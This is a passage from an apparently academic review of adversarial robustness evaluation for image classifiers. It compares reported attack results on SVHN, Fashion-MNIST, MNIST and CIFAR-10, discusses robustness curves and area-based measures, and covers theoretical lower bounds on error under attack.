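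The attack must have failed for another reason, because weaker attacks did better. FGSM reduced accuracy to 98.89%, and images computed on separately trained copies of the network reduced it to 98.40%. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as warning signs. The problem is clearer in networks trained with bell-shaped instead of uniform noise, which had 89.99% accuracy under FGSM and 95.91% under 100-step PGD. One possible cause is that the networks were so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero. Running the attack again with a margin loss would test this.

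The 99.49% is also implausible because the noise-trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues had failed on most FGSM images at a smaller budget.

### SVHN at 8/255

The best SVHN network in the same paper, trained with twenty noisy copies per image, had 80.21% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The highest AutoAttack result on SVHN appears to be 64.01%, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), from a WideResNet-28-10 trained adversarially with 50 million synthetic images. The previous best was 61.09%, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A method without adversarial training is unlikely to beat both by more than 16 points, so the 80.21% is probably far above the network's robust accuracy.

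Other SVHN figures at this budget are much lower. *CIFS* (2021), which proposes weighting a network's internal channels, reports 40.60% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with PGD. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests purification, in which a generative model removes noise from the image before classification. One setting reaches 45.12% under PGD averaged over the method's randomness.

| Work | Network and method | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
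|---|---|---|---|
| Chernyak and colleagues | ResNet-18, fixed random noise | PGD, 100 steps | 80.21% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-28-10, 50 million synthetic images | AutoAttack | 64.01% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | AutoAttack and another targeted attack | 61.09% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-28-10, no synthetic images | AutoAttack and another targeted attack | 56.83% |
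| *Divide and Conquer* | WideResNet-28-10, purification | PGD averaged over randomness | 45.12% |
| *CIFS* | ResNet-18, PGD training | AutoAttack | 40.60% |

All six figures are for the same dataset and budget, but they range over 40 points. *Divide and Conquer* compares purification under averaged PGD with adversarial training under AutoAttack, so its ranking depends partly on the attacks.

The 61.09% on SVHN can be compared unusually fairly with CIFAR-10, where the same 2021 method reached 60.73% robust accuracy with the same architecture, also at 8/255 and with synthetic images. The difference is smaller than the sampling error. SVHN therefore seems about as hard to defend as CIFAR-10, even though its unperturbed images are easy to classify, with the network reaching 94.39% clean accuracy.

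None of the recent SVHN work seems to have raised the record. Lin tested fast training methods on SVHN with a PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record holder. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to study which image features attacks exploit. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still includes one-step FGSM among its attacks on SVHN. RobustBench lists 99 networks for CIFAR-10 at one budget but has no SVHN leaderboard.

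### Fashion-MNIST at several budgets

There is even less evidence for Fashion-MNIST, which has no agreed budget and, it seems, no AutoAttack result that other papers treat as a reference. The most useful figures come from Addepalli and colleagues, who ran 1,000-step PGD on three datasets. Their own method trains a network to give similar logits for an image and a coarsely rounded copy of it, and uses coarser rounding for datasets with larger budgets.

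| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 3.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Rounded copies | 85.7% | 67.7% | 34.4% |
| PGD | 94.1% | 79.1% | 47.0% |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks have the same architecture and can be compared even though the attack budgets differ. The PGD-trained MNIST network must be at least as robust at 0.1 as at 0.3, so it is very likely more robust than the Fashion-MNIST network at equal budgets. A stronger attack might lower the 94.1% by several points, as happened to the 2017 network, but probably not by 15. We could not draw this conclusion if the dataset with the larger budget had the lower accuracy.

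At the same budget of 0.1, Chen and colleagues had measured 71.5% accuracy on their own adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network, lower than the 79.1% even though their attack was shorter. Differences in the networks and their training alone can produce a gap of that size between two papers.

Some recent comparisons cannot be used to rank datasets by robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that FGSM lowered accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it fell by 28.87% and 27.56%. But FGSM is a one-step attack, and such attacks can miss almost all of a network's adversarial examples, as they did with the CapsNet on MNIST. A smaller drop in accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

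### What a paper has to state

Most of these difficulties would disappear if papers stated a few more details.

- The budget needs a pixel range and a statement of whether it applies before or after normalisation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on Fashion-MNIST, gives both: pixel values run from 0 to 1, with no further normalisation.
- For the attack, a reader needs the loss, the step size, and the number of steps and restarts, or the name of a fixed test such as AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method has 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255.
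- A success rate should come with its definition. It may count any wrong label or only a chosen one, and may include images that the network already misclassified. If there is a detector, its false-alarm rate and the undetected rate belong beside the misclassification rate.
- The architecture, the amount of real and synthetic training data, and the budget used in training all affect the result. Chernyak and colleagues trained with noise of up to 16/255 on SVHN, twice the budget they tested.
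- If several networks were trained, the average and spread are more informative than the best one. The five CIFAR-10 networks of Chernyak and colleagues averaged 40.76% under 100-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 11.16 points, and the best had 51.92%.

Even careful papers contain errors that a reader cannot resolve from the text. Qin and colleagues report that the targeted detector-aware attack on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST succeeds 89.8% of the time in the main paper, but 78.1% in the appendix. The higher figure also appears in the appendix for a different attack, so it is probably a copying mistake. Chernyak and colleagues report the same 58.93% accuracy for their best CIFAR-10 network under seven steps of PGD in one table and under 20 steps in another. Other researchers can settle such questions by rerunning the attack when the trained networks are published. Addepalli and colleagues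 released both their networks and their code.

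## Measuring over a range of budgets

Robust accuracy at a single budget does not show how a network would do at a slightly larger or smaller one. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting robustness at every budget. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. Their curves plot the error rate instead, so they rise as the budget grows, but they contain the same information.

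The curve shows how far the test images are from their nearest adversarial examples. Let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image $i$, with $r_i = 0$ if the network gets the image wrong without an attack. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,r_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

A steep drop in accuracy means that many images have their nearest adversarial example at about the same distance. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2017 has such a drop just above 0.3, its training budget. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked it on 1,000 test images using PGD with 100 restarts. Its accuracy was 93.7% at a budget of 0.2, 87.6% at 0.3, 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35.

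### Curves that cross

If one network's curve lies above another's everywhere, that network is more robust at every budget, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found several crossings among small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The table converts the paper's error rates under PGD to accuracies.

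| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training did best at 1/255 and worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Training on a provable bound, which minimises an upper limit on the loss over the whole box, was five points behind adversarial training at 1/255 and 19 points ahead at 8/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, so a researcher could have justified reporting either ranking. The attack used a software library's default settings, and a stronger attack might change the budgets at which one method overtakes another.

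Curves cross when the images' distances from the decision boundary are distributed differently for different networks. Suppose one classifier has half its images right beside a decision boundary and half far away, while another has every image at a distance of 0.15. The first has 50% robust accuracy at budgets of both 0.1 and 0.2, while the second drops from 100% to 0%. Risse and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers whose ranking on one list is the opposite of their ranking on the other.

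They also checked 22 papers on robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and five covered the range of budgets extensively.

### The area under the curve

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, reduced each curve to one number in order to compare MNIST with CIFAR-10. If $f(\varepsilon)$ is accuracy under attack, their measure for budgets from $\varepsilon_0$ to $\varepsilon_1$ is

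$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The area divided by the width of the range is the average accuracy over that range. Dividing this average by the accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$, which is clean accuracy if $\varepsilon_0 = 0$, gives the share of its starting accuracy that the network keeps on average. Kunhardt and colleagues added this second division because their MNIST networks started at about 99% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 networks at about 80%, so a larger area might reflect only a higher starting accuracy.

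Croce and Hein provide the numbers for an example. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network using PGD with 100 restarts.

| Budget | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 91.9% | 74.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 2.4% |

The trapezoid rule, which Kunhardt and colleagues also use, joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Between 0 and 0.03 the average accuracy is (98.7% + 91.9%)/2 = 95.3%, which contributes an area of 0.953 × 0.03 = 0.0286. The other four intervals contribute 0.0167, 0.0115, 0.0053 and 0.0015, for a total of 0.0636. The measure is then

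$$R = \frac{0.0636}{0.987 \times 0.11} \approx 0.59$$

The same number also describes distances. An image adds to the area for as long as it survives, so its contribution is $r_i$, or $\varepsilon_1$ if it survives the whole range. With a range that starts at zero, $R$ is therefore an average over the $m$ images that the network classifies correctly without an attack:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\frac{\min(r_i,\varepsilon_1)}{\varepsilon_1}$$

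In the example, the average distance is 0.59 × 0.11 ≈ 0.064, counting any distance above 0.11 as 0.11. Croce and Hein measured an average of 0.066 on the same network with an attack that searches for the distances directly.

### Digits, objects and blended images

Kunhardt and colleagues trained three architectures: LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet50, a much deeper one; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They enlarged the MNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that networks for both datasets could start from the same weights. For each architecture, they used 20 sets of starting weights and trained one network per dataset from each set, without adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets of 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3.

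MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both their images and the task, so Kunhardt and colleagues made a third dataset by averaging a random MNIST image $M$ with a random CIFAR-10 image $C$:

$$F = 0.5\,M + 0.5\,C$$

Some networks were trained to name the digit in the blended image and others to name the object. The table gives the average $R$ of the fully trained networks.

| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
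|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, digits | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blended, objects | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

MNIST networks scored far higher than CIFAR-10 networks with every architecture, partly because the tasks differ. With LeNet, networks that named the digit in the blended images scored about three times as high as those that named the object. With the fully connected network, they scored more than six times as high. The task therefore affects robustness even when the pixel values stay the same. Ding and colleagues had already shown that changing only the pixel values affects it too.

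Scores were also lower on blended images than on the originals for the same task. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute this to the images' greater complexity, but blending also halves the contrast. A white stroke differs from a black background by 1 in MNIST and by about 0.5 in the blend, so a budget of 0.15 on the blend has roughly the same effect as 0.3 on the original. If accuracy on the original images is close to zero beyond 0.3, halving the contrast should halve the score. Half of the MNIST scores are 0.26, 0.29 and 0.16, close to the 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15 that the networks scored on blended digits. Lower contrast could therefore explain most of the drop for digits, though less of it if the MNIST networks kept some accuracy beyond 0.3.

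Training on one dataset before the other had small and inconsistent effects. Training on MNIST first raised LeNet's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.097 to 0.109 but lowered ResNet50's from 0.139 to 0.115.

### The attack, the range and the division

Kunhardt and colleagues chose FGSM because it had fooled their networks in preliminary tests and took less computation than PGD, which let them train more networks. They argue that a study proposing no defence does not need a strong attack. But a one-step attack like FGSM can miss many adversarial examples, even on ordinary networks like theirs.

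The scores are probably too high as a result. The ordinary MNIST network in the worked example had 2.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.11, and its accuracy can't be higher at larger budgets. Over the full range up to 0.3, its $R$ under PGD is therefore between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.31 to 0.57 for the MNIST networks under FGSM. The networks are different, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole gap.

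On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM sometimes rose again at large budgets, which true robust accuracy cannot do. Kunhardt and colleagues explain that very large perturbations saturate the image and bring accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 10% accuracy at every nonzero budget would score about 0.125, and ResNet50 scored 0.139, so much of the CIFAR-10 score may come from failed attacks.

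The two datasets rank in the same order under PGD as under FGSM, however. Croce and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 8.6% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 3/255, or 0.012, while their ordinary MNIST network still had 91.9% at the larger budget of 0.03.

Kunhardt and colleagues used one range for both datasets because different ranges would mean attacks of different strength. They set the upper end at 0.3 because many undefended classifiers fail there. But the choice of range strongly affects the scores. Under the same attack, the MNIST network in the example scores 0.59 with a range up to 0.11 and about 0.22 with a range up to 0.3.

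The range up to 0.3 also suits CIFAR-10 poorly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can lose nearly all its accuracy before 0.0125, the smallest nonzero budget in the study. The trapezoid rule replaces that decline with a straight line, so even a network with no accuracy at 0.0125 would score 0.0125/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.021. The fully connected network scored 0.023 on blended objects, so the measure could hardly have distinguished it from a more fragile one. A range that ended at 8/255 would show these differences but would barely test the MNIST networks.

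Dividing average accuracy by clean accuracy can rank a worse network higher. Suppose one network's accuracy falls linearly from 99% to 60% as the budget grows, and another's falls from 70% to 55%. The first network classifies more images correctly at every budget, but it scores 79.5/99 ≈ 0.80, while the second scores 62.5/70 ≈ 0.89. The division leaves out the images that a network misclassifies before the attack, which for the second network are 30% of all images. A classifier that always gave the same label would get a perfect score of 1, because an attack could not change its accuracy.

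In the study, all three architectures scored higher on CIFAR-10 after one pass through the training data than after full training. LeNet's score, for example, fell from 0.156 to 0.097. The barely trained networks presumably had much lower clean accuracy, so an attack had less accuracy to remove.

Kunhardt and colleagues reply that they want to measure how far accuracy falls relative to its starting point, and that subtracting clean accuracy would account less well for differences between datasets. They warn against using the measure to compare datasets with different numbers of classes, because guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 10% with ten. They also publish the curves without dividing by clean accuracy. In those curves, the MNIST and blended-digit networks start at about the same accuracy, and the blended-digit networks still lose accuracy faster.

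Dividing by clean accuracy raises CIFAR-10's score relative to MNIST's, because CIFAR-10 has the lower clean accuracy, but CIFAR-10 still scored lower. A paper that reports $R$ should also give clean accuracy, so that readers can multiply the two to recover the average accuracy over the range.

Göpfert and colleagues offer another way to give all networks the same starting point. Their margin curve counts an image as lost when the attacker can change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Every network then starts at 100%, but a classifier that always gives the same label stays at 100% for every budget.

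### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

PGD has to run again for every point on a robustness curve. *AttackBench* (2024) contrasts such fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

One run estimates $r_i$ for every test image, and the share of images with $r_i$ above each budget gives the full accuracy curve. If four images have distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, accuracy is 75% for budgets below 0.02, 50% from 0.02 to 0.05, 25% from 0.05 to 0.12, and zero beyond. Each estimate comes from a successful perturbation, so it can be too large but never too small, and the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

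The search is harder than PGD's because a label either changes or doesn't, so the constraint has no useful gradient. FAB, the attack by Croce and Hein that later became part of AutoAttack, avoids this problem by treating the network as linear near the current image. The boundary between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $l$ is then a flat surface at a distance of

$$\frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

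The denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient differences over all pixel values. If the logits differ by 2 and this sum is 40, the distance is 0.05, because moving every pixel value by 0.05 in the right direction makes the logits equal.

1. Estimate the distance to every wrong class and choose the nearest boundary.
2. Find the point on this boundary closest to the current image and the point on it closest to the original image, keeping pixel values valid.
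3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, or slightly beyond it to make sure of crossing the boundary.
4. If the network misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original.

The weighted average keeps the search close to the original image. Without it, the attack would find the boundary quickly, but often at a point further from the original than necessary. After the last step, the attack searches the line between the best adversarial example and the original for a closer one.

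For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, PGD took 31,900 seconds and FAB took 12,093 seconds, each with 100 restarts. Croce and Hein note that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller budget. The table compares the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under the two attacks.

| Network | Budget | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2017 PGD training | 0.3 | 87.6% | 88.5% |
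| | 0.325 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| | 0.35 | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 4/255 | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| | 8/255 | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| | 10/255 | 22.4% | 14.4% |

PGD was stronger on the MNIST network and FAB on the CIFAR-10 network, with gaps of up to 17 points. The two attacks gave nearly the same results at 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, so testing each network only at that budget would have missed the larger gaps elsewhere. A curve from a single minimum-norm attack can therefore be badly wrong over part of its range.

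### Combining minimum-norm attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. It measures computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Starting with no attacks, the method repeatedly adds the queries that improve the average result most per query, until it reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. For l-infinity budgets, most of the queries go to a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, which shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

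They chose the combinations using 17 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images per network. Over the whole l-infinity curve, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks. At the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, it was at least as strong on only five. At those budgets, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points more, or two images in 1,000.

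AutoAttack is still slightly better at a single standard budget, and it used fewer queries there, at most 6,691 on these networks. Measuring a whole curve requires running it again at each budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The differences over the whole curve are small enough that this approximation could have determined the outcome of some comparisons.

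Their results also show that the ranking of recent networks still depends on the budget. When they ranked ten ImageNet networks by AutoAttack accuracy at different l-infinity budgets, every network moved by at least two places. They propose ranking networks by the area under the curve. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network in the study, rather than by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest score, 87.7%, had only the third-highest accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy was 66.7%, against 67.9% and 67.8% for the two networks ahead of it, so its curve must cross both of theirs.

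This ranking removes the choice of a single budget, but it still depends on the range of budgets. The range extends until the imaginary network's accuracy reaches zero, so the most resistant images determine how much weight large budgets receive. Adding a network to the study can change the scores of all the others. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose as well as the area.

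Their combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge do not reliably test networks with masked gradients. This would matter on MNIST, where the gradient-free Square Attack often beat every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack.

To save computation, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new network without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established network's curve after 12,000. Extra queries can only lower a network's curve, so more queries on the new network cannot reverse the result, but a better attack on the established network could.

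## How much robustness the distance between classes allows

Low robust accuracy can be the fault of the network or of the data. If an attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same third image, no classifier can get both right. With an l-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, this is possible exactly when

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon$$

because the image halfway between the two is then within the budget of each. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in one image and 114 in the other. With a budget of 8 steps, both can move to 107. If the second value is 120, the first can only rise to 108 and the second can only fall to 112, so this one pixel keeps the images apart whatever the other pixels do.

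### The closest pair in each dataset

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest images with different labels. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, and the perturbation budget given here for it is the one they used. They did not measure Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Closest pair, training images | Closest pair, test and training image | Budget | Twice the budget |
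|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 8/255 | 0.063 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 8/255 | 0.063 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. The margin on MNIST is much narrower here than in the paper, which used a budget of 0.1. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two identical pictures with different labels and one very noisy picture. With Qin and colleagues' SVHN budget of 0.1, an attacker could make some pictures of different digits identical, because twice that budget exceeds the SVHN distance of 0.110.

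Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. On SVHN, images of different digits are at least 24 steps of an 8-bit pixel apart. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps keeps the image within 8 steps of the original and at least 16 from every image of another digit, so the label stays correct. They conclude that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

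Building this classifier requires every image that can occur in each class, including the test images. A real classifier is built from only the training images, and a test image may be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of its own. Ding and colleagues had noted that almost any two images are far apart in l-infinity distance. Among 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random pixel values and random labels, the closest pair would typically still be about 0.9 apart. A perfectly robust classifier would exist for those images too, but it would just be a list of images and labels, useless on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They expect close pairs to be too rare to appear in the test sets.

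The networks that Yang and colleagues trained fell short mainly on new images. Under ten-step PGD, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 93% accurate on its training images but 43.5% accurate on test images, much like the network of Ding and colleagues. Yang and colleagues then combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. On SVHN, adding dropout raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% on test images but lowered it from about 88% to 70% on training images. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES gained only 2.4 points, and adding it to ordinary PGD training gained nothing.

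### From confusable pairs to the least possible error

The distance between the closest pair of images from different classes does not show how many images are at risk. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack on a given set of images from two classes.

1. Take $k$ images from each class and measure the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other.
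2. Connect two images if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. An attacker can make these pairs identical.
3. Find the largest matching, which is the largest set of connected pairs in which no image appears twice.
4. Count one error for each pair. If the matching has $m$ pairs, the least possible error is

$$\frac{m}{2k}$$

Every classifier must make at least $m$ errors, because it fails on at least one image of each pair and the pairs have no images in common. A classifier with only $m$ errors also exists. By a classical theorem of graph theory, some set of $m$ images includes at least one image from every connection. A classifier that errs on those images can label the boxes of all the others correctly, because no two of the remaining images can be confused with each other.

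Here is a made-up set of three images per class, with the distance between each pair:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| A2 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can make two images identical if they are at most 0.2 apart. This connects A1 to all three B images and A2 to B1. The largest matching has two pairs, A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. The least possible error is therefore 2/6, or 33%, and a classifier achieves it by allowing errors only on A1 and B1. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave no other pair and give an error of only 1/6, so the method has to find the largest matching.

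At a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot make any two images from different classes identical, so the lowest possible error is zero. At 0.08, the lowest possible error is 1/6. At 0.15, A3 and B2 also become confusable. All six images can then be divided into three confusable pairs, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Here, moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs 0 if the attacker can merge them and 1 if not. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the lowest average cost equals one minus twice the least possible error. In the example, one of the three A images has to move at a cost of 1, so the lowest average cost is 1/3 and the least possible error is again 1/3. The result also holds for continuous distributions.

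Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in three datasets. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They chose the classes arbitrarily and report similar results for others.

| Dataset | Least possible error under l-infinity attack |
|---|---|
| MNIST | almost always zero below 0.5, then 50% |
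| Fashion-MNIST | almost always zero below 0.5, then 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | zero up to about 0.2, then rising |

The jump at 0.5 does not depend on the particular images, since the attacker can then turn any image grey. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual budget, so distances between these images cannot account for the errors of trained networks at the usual budgets. Distances also do not explain how SVHN compares with CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes are closer together in SVHN, but similar trained networks are about equally robust on both datasets.

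The paper's main results use Euclidean budgets, where the lowest possible error rises more gradually. An attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce the best classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so CIFAR-10's classes are further apart. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Ding and colleagues had likewise shown, using altered datasets, that class distance does not predict trained robustness.

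### Classes that overlap

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved a case in which the classes overlap. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $\mu_i \ge 0$ for one class and $-\mu_i$ for the other. The attacker's best strategy is to push every feature towards the other class, which erases any feature with $\mu_i$ at or below the budget. The least possible error is

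$$Q\left(\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\mu_i-\min(\mu_i,\varepsilon)\big)^2}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above $t$. Suppose there is one strong feature with $\mu = 1$ and there are 400 weak ones with $\mu = 0.1$, and the budget is 0.1.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack, uses all features | 1.3% | 34.4% |
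| Best under attack, uses only the strong feature | 15.9% | 18.4% |

In this example, no training method can remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in a similar example from earlier work overlap, while those in real image datasets do not.

But a sample from the overlapping distribution would also look well separated. With 2,000 examples per class, even the closest pair would typically differ by more than 2 in some feature, and the attacker can close a gap of only 0.2. The matching method would therefore return a least error of zero, although the true value is 18.4%. In general, the value from a sample is too low on average, because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance patterns in it. A result of zero therefore shows that some classifier could label the sampled images robustly, but not that any classifier could do so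 for all images of the same kind.

### Starting from a region of errors

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every real classifier makes some errors. In certain high-dimensional spaces, any region that contains even 1% of the points lies close to almost all the others, a property called concentration of measure. If images were distributed like this, an attacker could push almost any image into the error region of any classifier with 1% error.

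Let $E$ be the region where a classifier is wrong and $E_\varepsilon$ the larger region from which an attacker can reach it. If $\mu$ is the share of images in a region, the lowest possible error under attack for a classifier with a clean error of at least $\alpha$ is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\alpha\}$$

Nobody can try every region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues search among regions with a simple shape. They group the most densely packed training images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They enlarge each box by $\varepsilon$ on every side and call everything outside the enlarged boxes the error region. An image inside an original box is safe, because no permitted change takes it out of the enlarged box. They adjust how many images to cluster so that the error region keeps its required share of the training images and an attacker can move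 as few other images as possible into it.

The required share was 1% for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets. The table gives averages over ten runs on test images.

| Dataset | Budget | In the error region | Within the attacker's reach | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 6.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.92% | 11.56% | 5.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% | 18.87% | 12.74 |
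| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% | 1.34 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 8.55% | 13.82% | 5.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 12.19 |

The 11.56% for Fashion-MNIST and 10.17% for SVHN are not comparable, because the Fashion-MNIST budget is ten times larger. The SVHN region also covers 8.83% of the test images before any attack (compared with 5.21% of the training images), so the attacker adds only 1.34 points.

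To compare their estimates with the 2017 PGD-trained networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues used the same clean error as those networks. On MNIST, the network's error under attack was 10.70%, close to the estimate of 8.28%. On CIFAR-10, it was 52.96%, far above the estimate of 29.21%. They conclude that concentration cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, and that either better classifiers are possible or something else prevents them. The top RobustBench entry supports the first possibility, since it makes only about half as many errors under attack as the 2017 network.

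### Two answers for the same dataset

For Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the matching method gives a least error of zero and the concentration method gives 11.56%. These results are compatible because the methods calculate the least error over different sets of classifiers. Matching covers all classifiers, including a perfect one, and uses the labels to find images that an attacker can confuse. The concentration method does not use the labels and covers only classifiers that already misclassify a given share of images. Its result therefore cannot be below that share, however far apart the classes are. If the required share were zero, the error region could be empty and the result would also be zero.

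They also define a successful attack differently. In the matching method, as in most robustness tests, an attack succeeds if the predicted label differs from the original image's label. Mahloujifar and colleagues compare the prediction with the altered image's true label instead. The two definitions agree as long as the permitted changes do not alter the true label.

The concentration figures are estimates of a lower limit, and a classifier could still do better because the search covers only regions made from boxes. A region of another shape might let the attacker succeed on fewer images. The 11.56% shows that a region of errors this hard to reach exists for the Fashion-MNIST test images, but finding such a region is much easier than training a network whose errors all fall inside it.

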